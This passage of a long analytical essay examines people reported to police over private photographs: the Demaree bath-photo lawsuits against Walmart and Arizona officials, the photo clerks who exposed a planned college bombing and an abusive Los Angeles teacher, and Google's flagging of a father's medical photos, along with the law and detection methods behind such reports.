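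The inquiry still harmed the family. Police interviewed about three dozen of their friends, relatives and co-workers, according to the Miami Herald's summary of the family's lawsuit in *Couple's three girls were taken away*. The school where Lisa Demaree worked suspended her for a year, and the couple spent $75,000 on lawyers. She also told ABC News that their names went on a "central registry of sex offenders". She may have meant the state's register of child-abuse findings, since states normally put people on a sex-offender register only after a conviction.

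### The claim against Walmart

The family sued Walmart in 2009 over its "unsuitable print policy", which allowed staff to give a customer's pictures to the police. A federal judge in Phoenix ruled for the company, and the Ninth Circuit agreed in *Demaree v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (2013).

Walmart won mainly because Arizona has a second immunity law, besides the one for reports of child abuse. The Arizona Legislature's *13-3559. Reporting suspected visual depictions of sexual exploitation of a minor; immunity* lets a computer repairer, internet company "or other person" report suspected images found on a computer or "in any other storage medium", and gives anyone who does so in good faith immunity from civil liability. The Demarees accepted that this law applied and did not dispute the employees' good faith, but they argued that the immunity should cover only the employees, not Walmart. They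 said Walmart had let untrained people make reports in order to protect itself from prosecution and to placate staff who found such pictures upsetting.

The Ninth Circuit found no evidence that the company had acted in bad faith. It noted that the law requires only a suspicion, and that the person reporting doesn't need training or have to investigate first. Someone who reports honestly is therefore protected from liability, even if they were careless. The judges did not decide whether a company could be liable separately from its staff, because they thought the family would have lost either way.

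The family also accused Walmart of consumer fraud for not telling customers about the policy. Their lawyer, Richard Treon, told the judges that Walmart had warned customers for decades that it might call the police, but had stopped in 1989. He said it still had a warning on its website but none in its stores. According to Courthouse News, he wanted a notice telling customers that clerks would review pictures containing nudity and could report any they found "bothersome or troublesome".

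The court rejected this for two reasons. Customers who give a shop pictures to print cannot reasonably expect the contents to stay private. And people are presumed to know the law, so Walmart did not have to warn anyone that it might report suspected exploitation.

The first reason is sound in part, since somebody at the shop was bound to see the prints. But a customer can expect a clerk to look at a picture without expecting the clerk to call the police about it. The second reason is weaker. Courts presume that people know the law mainly so that nobody can escape a duty by pleading ignorance, and the Demarees were not trying to escape one. Even if they had known the statute, they would have known only that a clerk "may" report suspected exploitation. Parents who see a bath picture as innocent have no reason to connect it with that law. To foresee a report, they would have needed to know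 what Walmart's staff considered unsuitable. The decision is not a precedent, so another court could still side with the family on this point.

It is less clear how much a notice would achieve. A family that read it might print the bath pictures at home, but so might an abuser. The invented lab flags 12 innocent customers and four abusers. If a sign at the counter keeps half of each group away, the lab flags six innocent customers and two abusers, and precision stays at 25 per cent. If abusers read signs more carefully than innocent customers do, precision falls. Many customers would never read the notice, but it is still worth having because it costs almost nothing and lets those who do read it decide who sees their pictures. The abusers it warns off are also mostly people cautious enough to avoid a photo counter anyway.

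### The claims against officials

The family filed a second suit in state court against Arizona, the city of Peoria and the state attorney general's office. It alleged that their employees had told friends, relatives and co-workers that the Demarees had "sexually abused" their children by taking pornographic pictures, according to ABC30. A judge dismissed most of these claims because the family had filed them too late. The others failed because prosecutors have absolute immunity, according to Courthouse News' *Suit Against Social Workers Over Bathtub Photos Revived*.

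In 2011 the family filed a civil-rights suit in federal court. Krause settled. The trial judge then ruled for Pederson and Van Ness based on qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. The family appealed, and the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in January 2018.

The appeal judges first concluded that, taking the disputed facts in the family's favour, the removal was unconstitutional. Officials may remove a child without a court order only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the child is likely to suffer serious physical injury or molestation before they could get one. The juvenile court was closed until Tuesday, so getting an order would have taken days, but Pederson had identified no physical danger during that time. Her stated concern was "further exploitation", meaning more pictures.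 The existing pictures showed no sexual activity, there was no sign that the parents had distributed them, and the police had taken the cameras.

The court then asked whether a reasonable social worker would have known that in 2008. In a 2007 case, *Rogers v. County of San Joaquin*, it had ruled against a social worker who removed two small children from a maggot-infested home with unsecured guns. One child had lost his teeth to decay, but the court found no danger that couldn't wait the few hours needed for a warrant. The Demaree girls had suffered no physical harm, so the case for removing them was weaker.

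The court also drew on a 1999 Colorado case that began when a photo lab called the police about pictures of a partly clothed four-year-old, taken by her uncle, an artist. Officials did get a court order to remove her, but there was evidence that they had misled the judge who issued it, and the regional appeals court refused them immunity.

Jack Zouhary, one of the three judges in the Demaree case, agreed that a jury could find the removal unconstitutional, but he would have kept the immunity. No earlier case had dealt with a court closed for a long weekend, and he thought it unfair to expect a social worker to guess the answer on a Saturday night. As evidence for the removal, he noted that an interviewer had recommended that the father have no contact with the girls until the investigation ended, and that, according to the medical report, a normal examination does not rule out abuse.

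Zouhary was right that three days is a long time to leave a child with a suspected abuser. But the length of the wait matters only if something dangerous might happen during it, and Pederson had named no such danger. She and Van Ness also did not say they had relied on the interviews. If Pederson had given the interviewer's recommendation as her reason, the case would have been much closer.

Zouhary described the removal as a choice to "err on the side of caution". Marsha Berzon, another of the judges, explained in a separate opinion that this is misleading because taking children from their home is itself traumatic. She cited a study of 90 removed children that described feelings of abandonment, guilt and worthlessness. A social worker who removes a child needlessly therefore harms the child as well as the parents.

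The full court declined to rehear the case in April 2018, and no judge asked for a vote, according to Justia's *Lisa Demaree, et al v. John Krause, et al*. The suit went back to Phoenix but ended without a trial, so no jury decided whether the social workers had wronged the family. In *Demaree v. Krause* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona dismissed all claims at both sides' request, with each side paying its own costs. Suits often end this way after a settlement, but the order mentions no payment.

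By then Arizona had dealt with the problem of closed courts. The Arizona Department of Child Safety's *Court Authorized Removal Report* (2018) describes a new system, due to start that July, that would let child-safety workers ask a judge for a removal order at any hour. The legislature had approved these requests in 2017, so the Demaree ruling did not prompt them. A 2018 law, summarised in the Arizona House of Representatives' *SB 1395*, allowed removal without an order only when the child was likely to suffer serious harm before a judge could act. Today an investigator in Pederson's position could put her evidence to a judge on the Saturday night.

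### Three decisions, three parties

| Party | What the family blamed it for | How the claim ended |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | The report, and the lack of any warning | Immune, because its staff reported in good faith; no duty to warn |
| Detective | The investigation | Settled |
| Social workers | The removal | Lost their immunity on appeal; both sides then agreed to end the case |
| State, city and attorney general's office | Defamation | Mostly filed too late; immunity for prosecutors barred the rest |

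None of this would have happened without Walmart's call, but the store is the least to blame. Its employees reported their suspicion to people who could check it. They could have done better by comparing the eight pictures with the 136 others from the same family, but the law did not require them to.

The police had to follow up the report, and talking to the parents was a sensible start. Krause's worst mistake was telling Pederson, on the day of the search, to expect felony charges. Officers can hardly have had time by then to go through the computers they were seizing.

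The state decided to remove the girls. A spokesman for Child Protective Services told ABC News that when the police call about a matter, "we have an obligation to act". But the agency had already acted that day by having the girls examined and sending them home.

### Who should bear the cost

Lawrence Kasten, Walmart's lawyer, made the practical case for immunity at the 2013 hearing. If employees knew that a report could lead to an eight-hour deposition and cost their employer millions in legal fees, he said, they might put the pictures "back in the envelope" and forget about them.

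Immunity also takes away a company's reason to be careful. *Bath Photos & Wal-Mart* (Groos, 2009) points out that an Arizona shop can be guilty of a crime if it knowingly copies an illegal image. Staying silent therefore carries some risk for the shop, while a mistaken report carries almost none. Groos thought it extremely unlikely that Walmart would have been liable for printing the Demarees' pictures. But a company that faces no penalty for needless reports has little reason to find out how small its risk is, or to spend money on training. The mistake instead harms the family, which has the least say in whether anyone makes it.

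Kasten's argument is much stronger for a clerk than for Walmart, because a clerk can't afford a lawsuit, while a large company can insure itself and train its staff. One compromise would protect the clerk in every case but protect the company only if it had been careful. A short fixed list of requirements would work better than having a jury decide what "careful" meant, which would bring back the long depositions and lead managers to discourage reports. The company might have to show that it had trained the employee and that a manager had looked at the whole order. A judge could check both from a page of records.

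That rule might prevent some mistakes, but it probably would not have helped the Demarees. Three Walmart employees were involved in the report, and all testified that they acted out of concern for the children. A company can follow a careful procedure and still report an innocent family, and the family would then have no claim against anyone.

Compensation without fault would help such a family. A public fund could pay legal bills and lost wages once an inquiry had cleared the parents, and no clerk would have to fear a lawsuit. California already helps mandated reporters with their legal costs, so helping the people they report by mistake would be a modest extension. The public benefits when clerks report their suspicions, and nobody can know in advance which suspicions are wrong, so it seems fair for the public to share the cost, which might be small. If one print order in a million (an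 invented figure) ended as the Demarees' did, seven and a half cents an order would cover $75,000 in legal bills for each family.

A fund would sometimes pay a guilty parent whose abuse the state could not prove. Officials might hesitate to close a case if closing it triggered a payment, so a court's decision to return the children would be a better trigger than the agency's finding. Charging the payments to the agency would give it a reason to wait for a judge before removing a child, but it might sometimes wait too long.

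## When the clerk was right: De Anza College 2001 and Miramonte school 2010

In January 2001 a photo clerk in San Jose, California, called the police about a student who had posed for pictures with pipe bombs. Officers found the bombs that night, along with plans to use them at his college the next day. Almost ten years later, a technician near Los Angeles reported a roll of film that helped convict an elementary-school teacher of abusing 23 pupils. These two cases are the best evidence that film processors who report private pictures can prevent serious harm.

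### Prints in 24 hours

Al DeGuzman, 19, left his film at a Longs drugstore on the evening of 28 January and asked for it in 24 hours. Kelly Bennett, an 18-year-old university student, developed it the next evening. The pictures showed DeGuzman with guns, Molotov cocktails and pipe bombs. According to CBS News' *Bomb Suspect Faces 100 Years*, Bennett told reporters she noticed that the pipe bombs had nails taped to them and that DeGuzman had a shirt with the words "natural selection" on it.

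The California Court of Appeal's *P. v. DeGuzman* (2003) describes what she did next. Bennett showed the pictures to her supervisor, who declined to call the police and instead tried to phone the customer, but could not reach him. She then called her father, a police officer, who advised her to contact the police. She called 911 and mentioned that the customer was due to collect his order. Officers hid in the storage area and arrested DeGuzman when he came to the counter.

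According to *DeGuzman trial delayed* (Ionides, 2001), the clerks looked at the pictures at 6 p.m., the 911 call came at 6.02 and the arrest at 6.10. Bennett probably saw the pictures a little earlier, because two minutes is hardly enough for a talk with the supervisor, his attempt to reach the customer and a call to her father. Either way, DeGuzman nearly got his prints back before anyone called the police.

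Phoning the customer, as the supervisor suggested, was a bad idea here because it could have warned DeGuzman. It would have been a kind way to deal with an ambiguous photo of a child in the bath, since a parent can often explain one in a sentence. A shop can reasonably ask the customer first when the likely explanation is innocent and a guilty customer could do little harm with a few hours' warning, but pipe bombs covered in nails met neither condition.

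The law also gave Bennett little guidance. California's reporting act deals with child abuse, so it did not require her to report an adult with bombs, and its rule against managers blocking a report did not apply. Company policies could be just as narrow. Two years after the arrest, the Lawrence Journal-World's *Photo labs develop porn-reporting policies* reported that Ritz Camera and Walmart trained employees to contact the police only in clear cases of child pornography. A clerk who strictly followed that training would have given DeGuzman his prints.

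### What the police found

A bomb-squad officer searched DeGuzman's bedroom at 2.30 the next morning, about eight hours after Bennett's call. According to the California Court of Appeal, police found a large propane bomb, 34 pipe bombs, 19 Molotov cocktails, five rifles and shotguns, and more than 900 rounds of ammunition. His computer records described two years of preparation for a massacre modelled on the one at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999. He planned to attack De Anza College in Cupertino, where he was a student, at lunchtime on 30 January. In a recording from the 29th, he said he wanted to kill at least 20 people. The authorities evacuated more than 10,000 students that morning and found no bombs on the campus.

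Judge Robert Ahern tried the case without a jury because DeGuzman's lawyers worried that the attacks of 11 September would influence jurors. In April 2002 he convicted DeGuzman on 108 counts, one for possessing each of 54 devices and one for intending to harm people with each. Ahern dismissed six more counts because the Molotov cocktails they covered had no wicks, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet's *Student convicted of plotting attack at De Anza College*. That probably explains why Ionides, in *This Boy's Plan*, counted about 25 Molotov cocktails and the appeal judges only 19.

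The defence said that the massacre was a fantasy and that DeGuzman wanted to be caught. He had edited his high-school yearbook and had always developed his own film, so he knew that someone at the drugstore would see the pictures. His lawyer, Craig Wormley, said DeGuzman had predicted in his last journal entry that he would take the film to Longs and probably get caught. A forensic psychologist testified that DeGuzman was lonely and depressed, and that collecting weapons relieved his stress.

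Reid Meloy, another forensic psychologist, told Ionides that DeGuzman's trip to the drugstore might well have been a way of turning himself in. But he thought DeGuzman would very probably have carried out the attack if nobody had stopped him, because people who only fantasise do not build up such an arsenal. This seems the most convincing account. Someone can half hope to be caught and still go ahead, and DeGuzman had left the matter to a clerk he had never met. Even if he was asking for help, as the defence claimed, Bennett was right to call, because the supervisor's plan would have left his request unanswered.

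It is much harder to say how many lives she saved. Police told CBS News that the attack could have killed up to 50 people. Bennett's mother later said federal agents had estimated that she saved 150 to 250 lives, according to ABC30's *De Anza College pitches in for campus hero*. Tom Farris, the prosecutor, was more careful. "We'll never know what was averted," he said in CNN's *College Student Convicted of Planning Mass Murder at School* (2002).

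Metro Silicon Valley's *Jaw Dropper* reported that Ahern, while researching an unrelated case, found rulings that seemed to treat a collection of weapons in one place as a single offence. He dismissed all but two of the convictions and sentenced DeGuzman to seven years. In November 2003 the appeal judges ruled that each bomb was a separate crime and ordered Ahern to pronounce judgment on all 108 counts. The final sentence was 80 years, according to ABC30; accounts that give seven years report only the first sentence. DeGuzman killed himself in 2004.

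Reporting him was also hard on Bennett, although the country treated her as a hero. At the trial she was overcome by emotion and had to leave the courtroom for a while. When Wormley asked why, Bennett said she felt bad about having to point DeGuzman out, according to Ionides in *Best-Laid Plans*.

### Forty-eight pictures of a classroom

Mark Berndt had taught at Miramonte Elementary School in South Los Angeles for more than 30 years when he left a roll of film at a CVS in Redondo Beach in late 2010. The prints showed pupils blindfolded and with tape over their mouths, some with a large cockroach on their faces. In several, Berndt had an arm around the children and everybody was smiling. A technician called the police.

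Sources disagree about when this happened and how many pictures there were. The Los Angeles Times' *Timeline* says the technician noticed them in October, while Easy Reader News' *LAUSD teacher's lewd acts were first discovered in Redondo Beach* dates the call to 18 November and counts 48 photographs. The Associated Press also says November but reports about 40 images. Easy Reader News, the local paper, is probably right on both points because it interviewed the police department that took the call. Sergeant Shawn Freeman, who reviewed the first report there, also gave the count as 48 in CBS News' *Tip From Photo Developer Led To Teacher's Arrest*.

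Freeman said that something improper was obviously going on in the pictures but that it took an investigation to find out what. His colleagues established that the room in the background was not in a Redondo Beach school. They traced Berndt through the name on the order form, which was easier because the name was unusual. In December they passed the case to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department.

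On 3 January 2011 a detective went to Berndt's classroom and found a spoon and a container in a bin. DNA tests later identified Berndt's semen on the spoon. Investigators concluded he had fed semen to pupils as part of what he called a game, and one of the 48 pictures turned out to show this. The school district put him on leave on 7 January, seven weeks after the call, and fired him four days later. The school had been on a break when the film came in, and Redondo Beach police chief Joe Leonardi said Berndt was out of the classroom before classes resumed.

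Detectives spent the next year interviewing about 80 potential witnesses, many of them children. They arrested Berndt on 30 January 2012, and prosecutors charged him with lewd acts on 23 children. In November 2013 he pleaded no contest to all 23 counts, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The school district paid about $30 million to settle the first group of families' claims and agreed in 2014 to pay another $139 million.

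A year is a long time to leave a man like Berndt free, but he no longer had a class, so the detectives could take the time to be thorough. "If you jump forward without the facts you can lose the case," Leonardi told Easy Reader News. Officials in Arizona took the Demaree girls from their parents much faster and on weaker evidence. Berndt's employer could keep him away from the children without taking any child from home, which made it easier to act early and still investigate slowly.

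The photographs were important because the children had not understood what was happening to them. According to the Associated Press, no child seems to have complained about the "games", and some appeared to enjoy them. In 1994 a girl had said that Berndt tried to touch her, but prosecutors declined to charge him because her word against his was not enough. The photographs gave them evidence that Berndt had created himself.

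California law may not have required the technician's call, although news reports said it did. The clause on film processors covers images of sexual conduct, and the closest item on its list is sadomasochistic abuse intended to arouse the viewer. A lawyer could argue that the blindfolds and tape qualified, but a technician who saw smiling pupils in a classroom might have decided in good faith that the clause did not apply. California broadened its definition of a film processor later in 2012 but kept this list of acts as the test.

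### The pictures that nobody seems to have reported

Police found more than 400 further photographs in Berndt's home. Shortly after his arrest, investigators found about 200 more on a computer at a CVS photo centre in the same part of Los Angeles County. These showed at least 25 children who were not in the original batch, according to LAist's *200 More Photos of Kids Taken by Miramonte Teacher Found*.

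At least one other order had therefore probably gone through a CVS lab. If it came before the reported roll, staff had either missed similar pictures or seen them and said nothing. But the published accounts do not date the 200 pictures or indicate whether anybody flagged them, so Berndt may instead have ordered them after the report, while detectives were investigating him. CBS News found a notice in another CVS, a mile from his home, telling employees to alert a manager if anyone collected an order in his name. The notice suggests that the company was watching for his orders by the time of the arrest, but it does not show what the company had noticed before.

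The possible miss matters because prosecutors charged Berndt with acts going back to 2008. If an earlier roll did go unreported, the system that stopped him in 2010 had missed an earlier chance to stop him. Different technicians may have looked at the same kind of picture and reached different conclusions.

### A soldier's film and a shooting video

In May 2003 a young British soldier, home from Iraq, left a film at a shop in Tamworth, England. Staff called the police about pictures of soldiers abusing Iraqi captives, one of whom was tied up and hanging from a forklift truck. Courts martial in Germany later jailed four soldiers, including the photographer. As at Miramonte, the photographer had recorded his own offence and paid a stranger to print the pictures.

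The second report is harder to judge. In January 2006 a customer asked a Circuit City electronics store in Mount Laurel, New Jersey, to copy a videotape to DVD. The tape showed a group of men firing guns in the Pocono Mountains of Pennsylvania and shouting "Allahu Akbar", Arabic for "God is greatest". The clerk told the police, and the FBI sent two paid informants to befriend the men. Agents made arrests in May 2007, and in December 2008 a jury convicted five men of conspiring to kill soldiers at Fort Dix, a nearby army base, but acquitted them of attempted murder. Four received life sentences and the fifth got 33 years.

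The men's supporters say the informants created the plot. One informant had a fraud conviction and the other was facing deportation, so both had reasons to please the FBI. Three of the convicted men, who are brothers, have always denied knowing of any plan to attack the base. Prosecutors answered with recordings of one defendant scouting the base and of others talking about jihad. They also pointed out that another defendant had supplied a map of Fort Dix and that two of the brothers had tried to buy automatic rifles. A federal appeals court upheld the conspiracy convictions in 2011.

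The verdicts do not show whether the clerk had found a plot. Men who shoot at targets and shout religious phrases may be training for an attack or enjoying a holiday, and the evidence of a conspiracy came after the informants were involved. It was reasonable for the clerk to report what he had seen. But the case does not prove that a clerk can recognise a terrorist on tape, because nobody knows what these men would have done if the FBI had left them alone.

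### Why some pictures are better evidence than others

Bennett and the CVS technician both saw something specific and very unusual. Many innocent Americans have photographs of themselves with guns, but hardly any have pictures of pipe bombs covered in nails. Nearly every family with small children has taken a bath picture, but very few people photograph pupils with tape over their mouths.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose labs handle 100,000 envelopes, of which 500 come from people who abuse children, the same base rate as in the earlier example. Compare two rules:

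| Rule | Abusers' envelopes flagged | Innocent envelopes flagged | Precision | Abusers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report any child's nudity | 1 in 5, or 100 | 1 in 20, or 4,975 | 2% | 400 |
| Report only bound or gagged children | 1 in 50, or 10 | 1 in 100,000, or about 1 | 91% | 490 |

The second rule is nearly always right because innocent customers very rarely bring in pictures this extreme. Few abusers do either, so the rule misses 98 per cent of them. A shop that reports only such pictures can therefore be right in almost every report and still catch very few offenders.

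The nudity rule would also have missed the film that exposed Berndt, judging by published descriptions of the 48 pictures, which mention blindfolds, tape and insects but no nudity. It would have flagged the bath pictures that Cynthia Stewart took in Ohio and the Demarees took in Arizona. Hash matching would not have helped in Redondo Beach either, since nobody had catalogued Berndt's pictures. The technician had to notice that the pictures showed things that did not belong in a classroom.

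That was a judgement about context, and Bennett made one too. The clerks who reported innocent parents had also looked at a picture and felt that something was wrong, but they were worried about what a parent had been thinking while taking an ordinary picture. In San Jose and Redondo Beach, the scene itself was abnormal, and the clerk could see that without guessing at anybody's desires.

The police could also check the San Jose report against physical evidence within hours. If DeGuzman had been posing with props for a student film, the bomb squad would have found that the bombs were fake, and the report would have done him little harm. Miramonte took longer because officers first had to identify the classroom, but the detective who visited it found a spoon that a laboratory could test. The Fort Dix tape could not be checked this way because the supposed crime lay in what the men intended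 to do.

A quick check protects innocent customers only if officials accept its result. A search of Jacqueline Mercado's room in Texas found nothing incriminating, but that did not help her, because the suspicion rested on how people interpreted her pictures, which no search could disprove.

### Successes make the news

The De Anza and Miramonte cases are famous because the clerks were right, so they are poor evidence that photo labs were good at catching dangerous people. Chains and police forces had no figures in 2003, but told the Lawrence Journal-World they believed child-pornography cases from photo labs were rare. In 2012 Juan Perez, a Los Angeles police detective, told the Associated Press that his department's unit for sexually abused children still investigated several tips a year from photo technicians. He could not give an exact number, and the article does not say how many led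 to charges.

The earlier invented lab flagged 16 customers, four of them abusers. If a newspaper reports all four arrests but hears from only one of the 12 innocent families, its readers see four good reports and one bad one. They will think that the lab is right 80 per cent of the time, when its precision is 25 per cent. The abuser whom the lab missed gets no story at all. (Lawsuits by innocent families can distort the picture in the other direction, since a long court case produces far more coverage than a quiet arrest.)

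Reports that the police ignored are even less visible. Leonardi said it was easy for an officer to discount pictures that contained no direct evidence of a crime, and he praised his own officers for not doing so. Presumably officers elsewhere have seen equally odd pictures of smiling children and taken no action. Reports can also fail before they reach the police, as Bennett's would have if she had accepted her supervisor's decision.

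Missed cases usually become public only if a later report succeeds or something terrible happens. Investigators found the 200 extra Miramonte pictures because they were already looking into Berndt. The public learned only after the 2026 Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada that OpenAI had banned the attacker months earlier without telling the police.

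## Google's flagging of a father's medical photographs, 2021

In February 2021 Google closed a San Francisco father's account and reported him to the authorities over pictures he had taken of his son's infection. His phone had copied the pictures to Google's servers, whereas with film he would have had to hand them to a lab. Google's software flagged the pictures, and a human reviewer agreed. The police soon decided that he had committed no crime, but Google never restored his account.

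### From a sick toddler to a closed account

The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) identifies the father only as Mark. On a Friday night he noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen and sore, and he photographed them with his Android phone to keep track of the problem. His wife booked a video consultation for the next morning, and a nurse asked for pictures in advance. His wife sent a few close-ups to her own phone and uploaded them to the health provider's messaging system. The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* reports that one of them showed Mark's hand, which he had used to make the swelling easier to see. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered, according to Gizmodo's *Google Flagged Parents’ Photos of Sick Children as Sexual Abuse*.

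Mark's phone also backed up pictures to Google automatically. Two days after he took the medical photographs, Google disabled his account for "harmful content" that might be illegal. He guessed the reason at once and filled in an appeal form explaining the infection. A few days later, Google rejected the appeal without explanation.

He had lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, including the record of his son's first years. Google was also his mobile phone company, so he lost his number. Without the number or the email address, he could not receive the security codes he needed to log in to accounts at other companies.

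Google had meanwhile sent a report to the CyberTipline, and within a week of the photographs the San Francisco police were searching Mark's data. Their warrants covered his internet searches, location history and messages, and every document, photo and video he had stored with Google. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". He had tried to contact Mark but couldn't reach him, because Google's ban had disabled Mark's phone number and email address. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter that December. He sent Google the police report with a second appeal, but Google refused again and later permanently deleted the account. Mark talked to a lawyer about suing but decided it was "probably not worth $7,000".

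The day after Mark's troubles began, the same thing happened to a father in Houston, whom The New York Times calls Cassio. A paediatrician had asked him for pictures of his son's infection. His phone backed them up to Google Photos, and he sent them to his wife through Google's chat service. He was buying a house, and his mortgage broker became suspicious when he suddenly changed his email address. A Houston detective called him in and quickly cleared him after seeing his messages with the paediatrician. Google kept his account closed too.

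In the photo-lab cases from Ohio, Texas and Arizona, officials did most of the harm after a lab or shop reported a customer. In Mark's case, the police checked the facts and stopped investigating, but Google kept punishing him. The police inquiry was still very intrusive, because Google's report exposed most of what Mark had written, photographed or searched for, while a clerk's report might expose a few rolls of film.

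### How software recognises a picture

Google uses both hash matching and a classifier to find CSAM. For hash matching, it keeps a list of fingerprints of pictures that trained reviewers have judged to be CSAM. It stores each fingerprint with a category, apparently without keeping the picture.

A digital picture is a grid of dots, and its file records the colour and brightness of each one as numbers. A hash function scrambles and condenses those numbers into a short string of characters, which serves as the file's fingerprint. A common function called MD5 always produces 32 characters. The same file always produces the same string, changing one dot produces a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the picture. *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), a ruling by the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, cites an estimate that two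 different files have about one chance in nine quintillion of sharing a hash.

An offender can defeat this kind of hash by resizing the picture, so companies also use fingerprints that tolerate small changes, such as PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009. Google's formula is secret, but a simple program of this type could shrink every picture to 64 grey squares, then write a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for each darker one. A resized copy's fingerprint might differ from the original's in two or three places, so the program would count two pictures as the same if their fingerprints differed in no more than five.

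That tolerance makes false matches more likely. There are 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 18 quintillion, possible fingerprints. Only one of them matches a given picture exactly, but about 8.3 million match if the software allows up to five differences. For random fingerprints, the chance of a false match rises from one in 18 quintillion to one in 2.2 trillion. If a billion uploads were compared with a million known pictures, the stricter rule would almost certainly produce no false matches, while the looser one would produce about 450. Real photographs are not random and real systems use longer fingerprints, so these figures don't estimate Google's errors. But any system that catches altered copies will sometimes flag pictures that only resemble the known ones.

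Hash matching also repeats the judgement of whoever first classified a picture. If that reviewer mistook a lawful photograph for an illegal one, the software will flag every copy of it. Jasper (2022), then a vice-president at Google, writes in *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* that the company guards against this by checking every hash it receives from outside organisations before using it.

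Mark had just taken his pictures, so they were on nobody's list and hash matching could not have flagged them. A classifier can flag new pictures, and Google had introduced one in 2018. Engineers train a classifier on a large collection of pictures already labelled as abusive or innocent. The program scores each picture, and whenever the score is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring the next score closer to the label. After many rounds, the program can score pictures outside the collection. The company chooses a threshold and sends pictures that score above it to a reviewer.

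A classifier can therefore find a child whose abuse nobody has discovered, which is the main reason for having one. By Jasper's figures, about 90 per cent of the imagery Google reported in 2022 matched known CSAM, so roughly a tenth was new. Jasper wrote that Google had designed its system not to flag a child playing in a bathtub or a garden. That would have spared many of the parents whom photo labs reported. A medical close-up is probably much harder to distinguish from abuse, because it leaves out the bath, the toys and the rest of the room, and shows just what the classifier was trained to detect.

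### What the reviewer could and could not see

Jasper said Google's policy is for a person to look at every new picture the classifier flags before Google reports it. Mark's reviewer saw an explicit close-up of a child. The New York Times reporter, who also saw the pictures, found the decision to flag them understandable. But the reviewer could not see the nurse's request, which had come through the health provider, or the doctor's diagnosis. Kate Klonick, a law professor, told the Times it is hard to account for "things that are invisible in a photo", such as the intentions of the person who took it.

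Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, said the company had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers would recognise medical conditions. She said the reviewers had not detected a rash or redness in Mark's pictures. But Mark had been worried about swelling, which is difficult to judge without knowing what the child normally looks like, and reviewers, unlike doctors, can't ask.

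Lilley gave a second reason for keeping the account closed. After the flag, Google searched the rest of Mark's account and found a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark no longer had access to the video. He said his family slept without pajamas, and he thought the video probably showed his wife and son on a morning he had wanted to remember.

In the Utah case, the other pictures from the session helped clear the parents. Google also looked beyond the first picture, but became more suspicious. The video may well have troubled a reviewer who had already decided that Mark was probably an abuser. Somebody who knew about the infection would have considered it weak evidence of abuse, since many small children get into bed with undressed parents. The police, who had access to both the account and the circumstances, closed the case.

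EFF argued that both the software and the human check had failed, and pointed out that Google had flagged the two fathers within a day of each other. It wrote that this might be coincidence or a sign that something was particularly wrong with the system at the time. Two cases are too few to tell, but they do show that adding a human reviewer does not help much if the reviewer sees only what the software saw.

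The CyberTipline said it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims in 2021. Mark's and Cassio's sons were among them.

### A duty to report, but not to search

Federal law did not require Google to scan Mark's pictures. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) requires an online company to report apparent CSAM to the CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible" after it gains "actual knowledge" of it. But the company does not have to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for such material, as the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026) notes. Iowa and Oregon likewise required film processors to report such material if they knew of it, but not to search for it.

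Google scans anyway, partly because it has a business interest in keeping CSAM off its services. In 2020 it sent 547,875 reports, slightly more than one a minute. A company that doesn't scan will know of much less to report, as would a photo lab that never opened its envelopes.

Once a company has found suspected child sexual abuse material, it has a strong legal incentive to report it. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, a company with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly fails to report can currently be fined up to $850,000, and up to $1 million for a repeat offence. Companies face no matching fine for reporting too much, and they have broad immunity.

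The word "apparent" also favors reporting. The law does not define it, but the Fourth Circuit, in *United States v. Lowers* (2026), read it as including pictures that "may or may not actually depict CSAM but appear to do so". On that reading, a reviewer who thought Mark's pictures looked illegal had to report them. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who studies these crimes, agreed with the police that medical pictures are not illegal, but the reviewer didn't know that they were medical. The report is therefore easier to defend than what Google did afterwards, because the reporting duty did not require Google to close the account or to keep it closed after the police had finished.

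Google also told The New York Times that it scans only after the user takes an "affirmative action", and that it counts a phone backing up its photos as one. This stretches the phrase, because someone who switched on automatic backup years ago may not be thinking about Google at all while photographing a sick child, whereas a customer who hands a roll of film to a clerk has decided to let a stranger see those particular pictures.

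### When nobody at the company has opened the file

Because the duty does not require Google to search, courts generally treat the scanning as the company's own choice. This matters because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. In February 2026, Wisconsin's Supreme Court unanimously held that Google was a private actor when it scanned a user's account, as Courthouse News reported.

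Under the private search doctrine, the police may then repeat a private party's search without a warrant, provided they go no further. The leading case is *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), in which FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found white powder in it and called federal agents. The agents could look again without a warrant because they were virtually certain to find nothing else of significance. In an earlier case, *Walter v. United States* (1980), the recipients of a misdelivered package of films had read only the explicit labels. The Supreme Court held that federal agents needed a warrant to watch the films.

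A report from a photo lab fits *Jacobsen* easily, because the technician has already seen the prints that the officer looks at. Mark's case fits too, since a reviewer had opened his pictures and the police got warrants for everything else. But when Google's software finds a hash match, it often sends the report without anyone at the company opening the file, so the first person to look at it may be a police officer.

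That happened in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google's software had matched four email attachments to known images and reported them with the code "A1", which means a sexual act involving a child who has not reached puberty. Nobody at Google or at NCMEC, the center that runs the CyberTipline, opened them. An agent in San Diego opened them without a warrant, then used detailed descriptions of them to get a warrant for the rest of the account. The court held that the agent had gone beyond the private search because he learned much more than Google's report contained, and it threw out the conviction. A California appeals court had upheld the same search a year earlier.

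The Second Circuit also required a warrant in *United States v. Maher* (2024), as did the Fourth Circuit in March 2026. In July the Eleventh Circuit ruled that no warrant was needed, as the Fifth and Sixth Circuits had earlier. Three weeks later the D.C. Circuit avoided the question.

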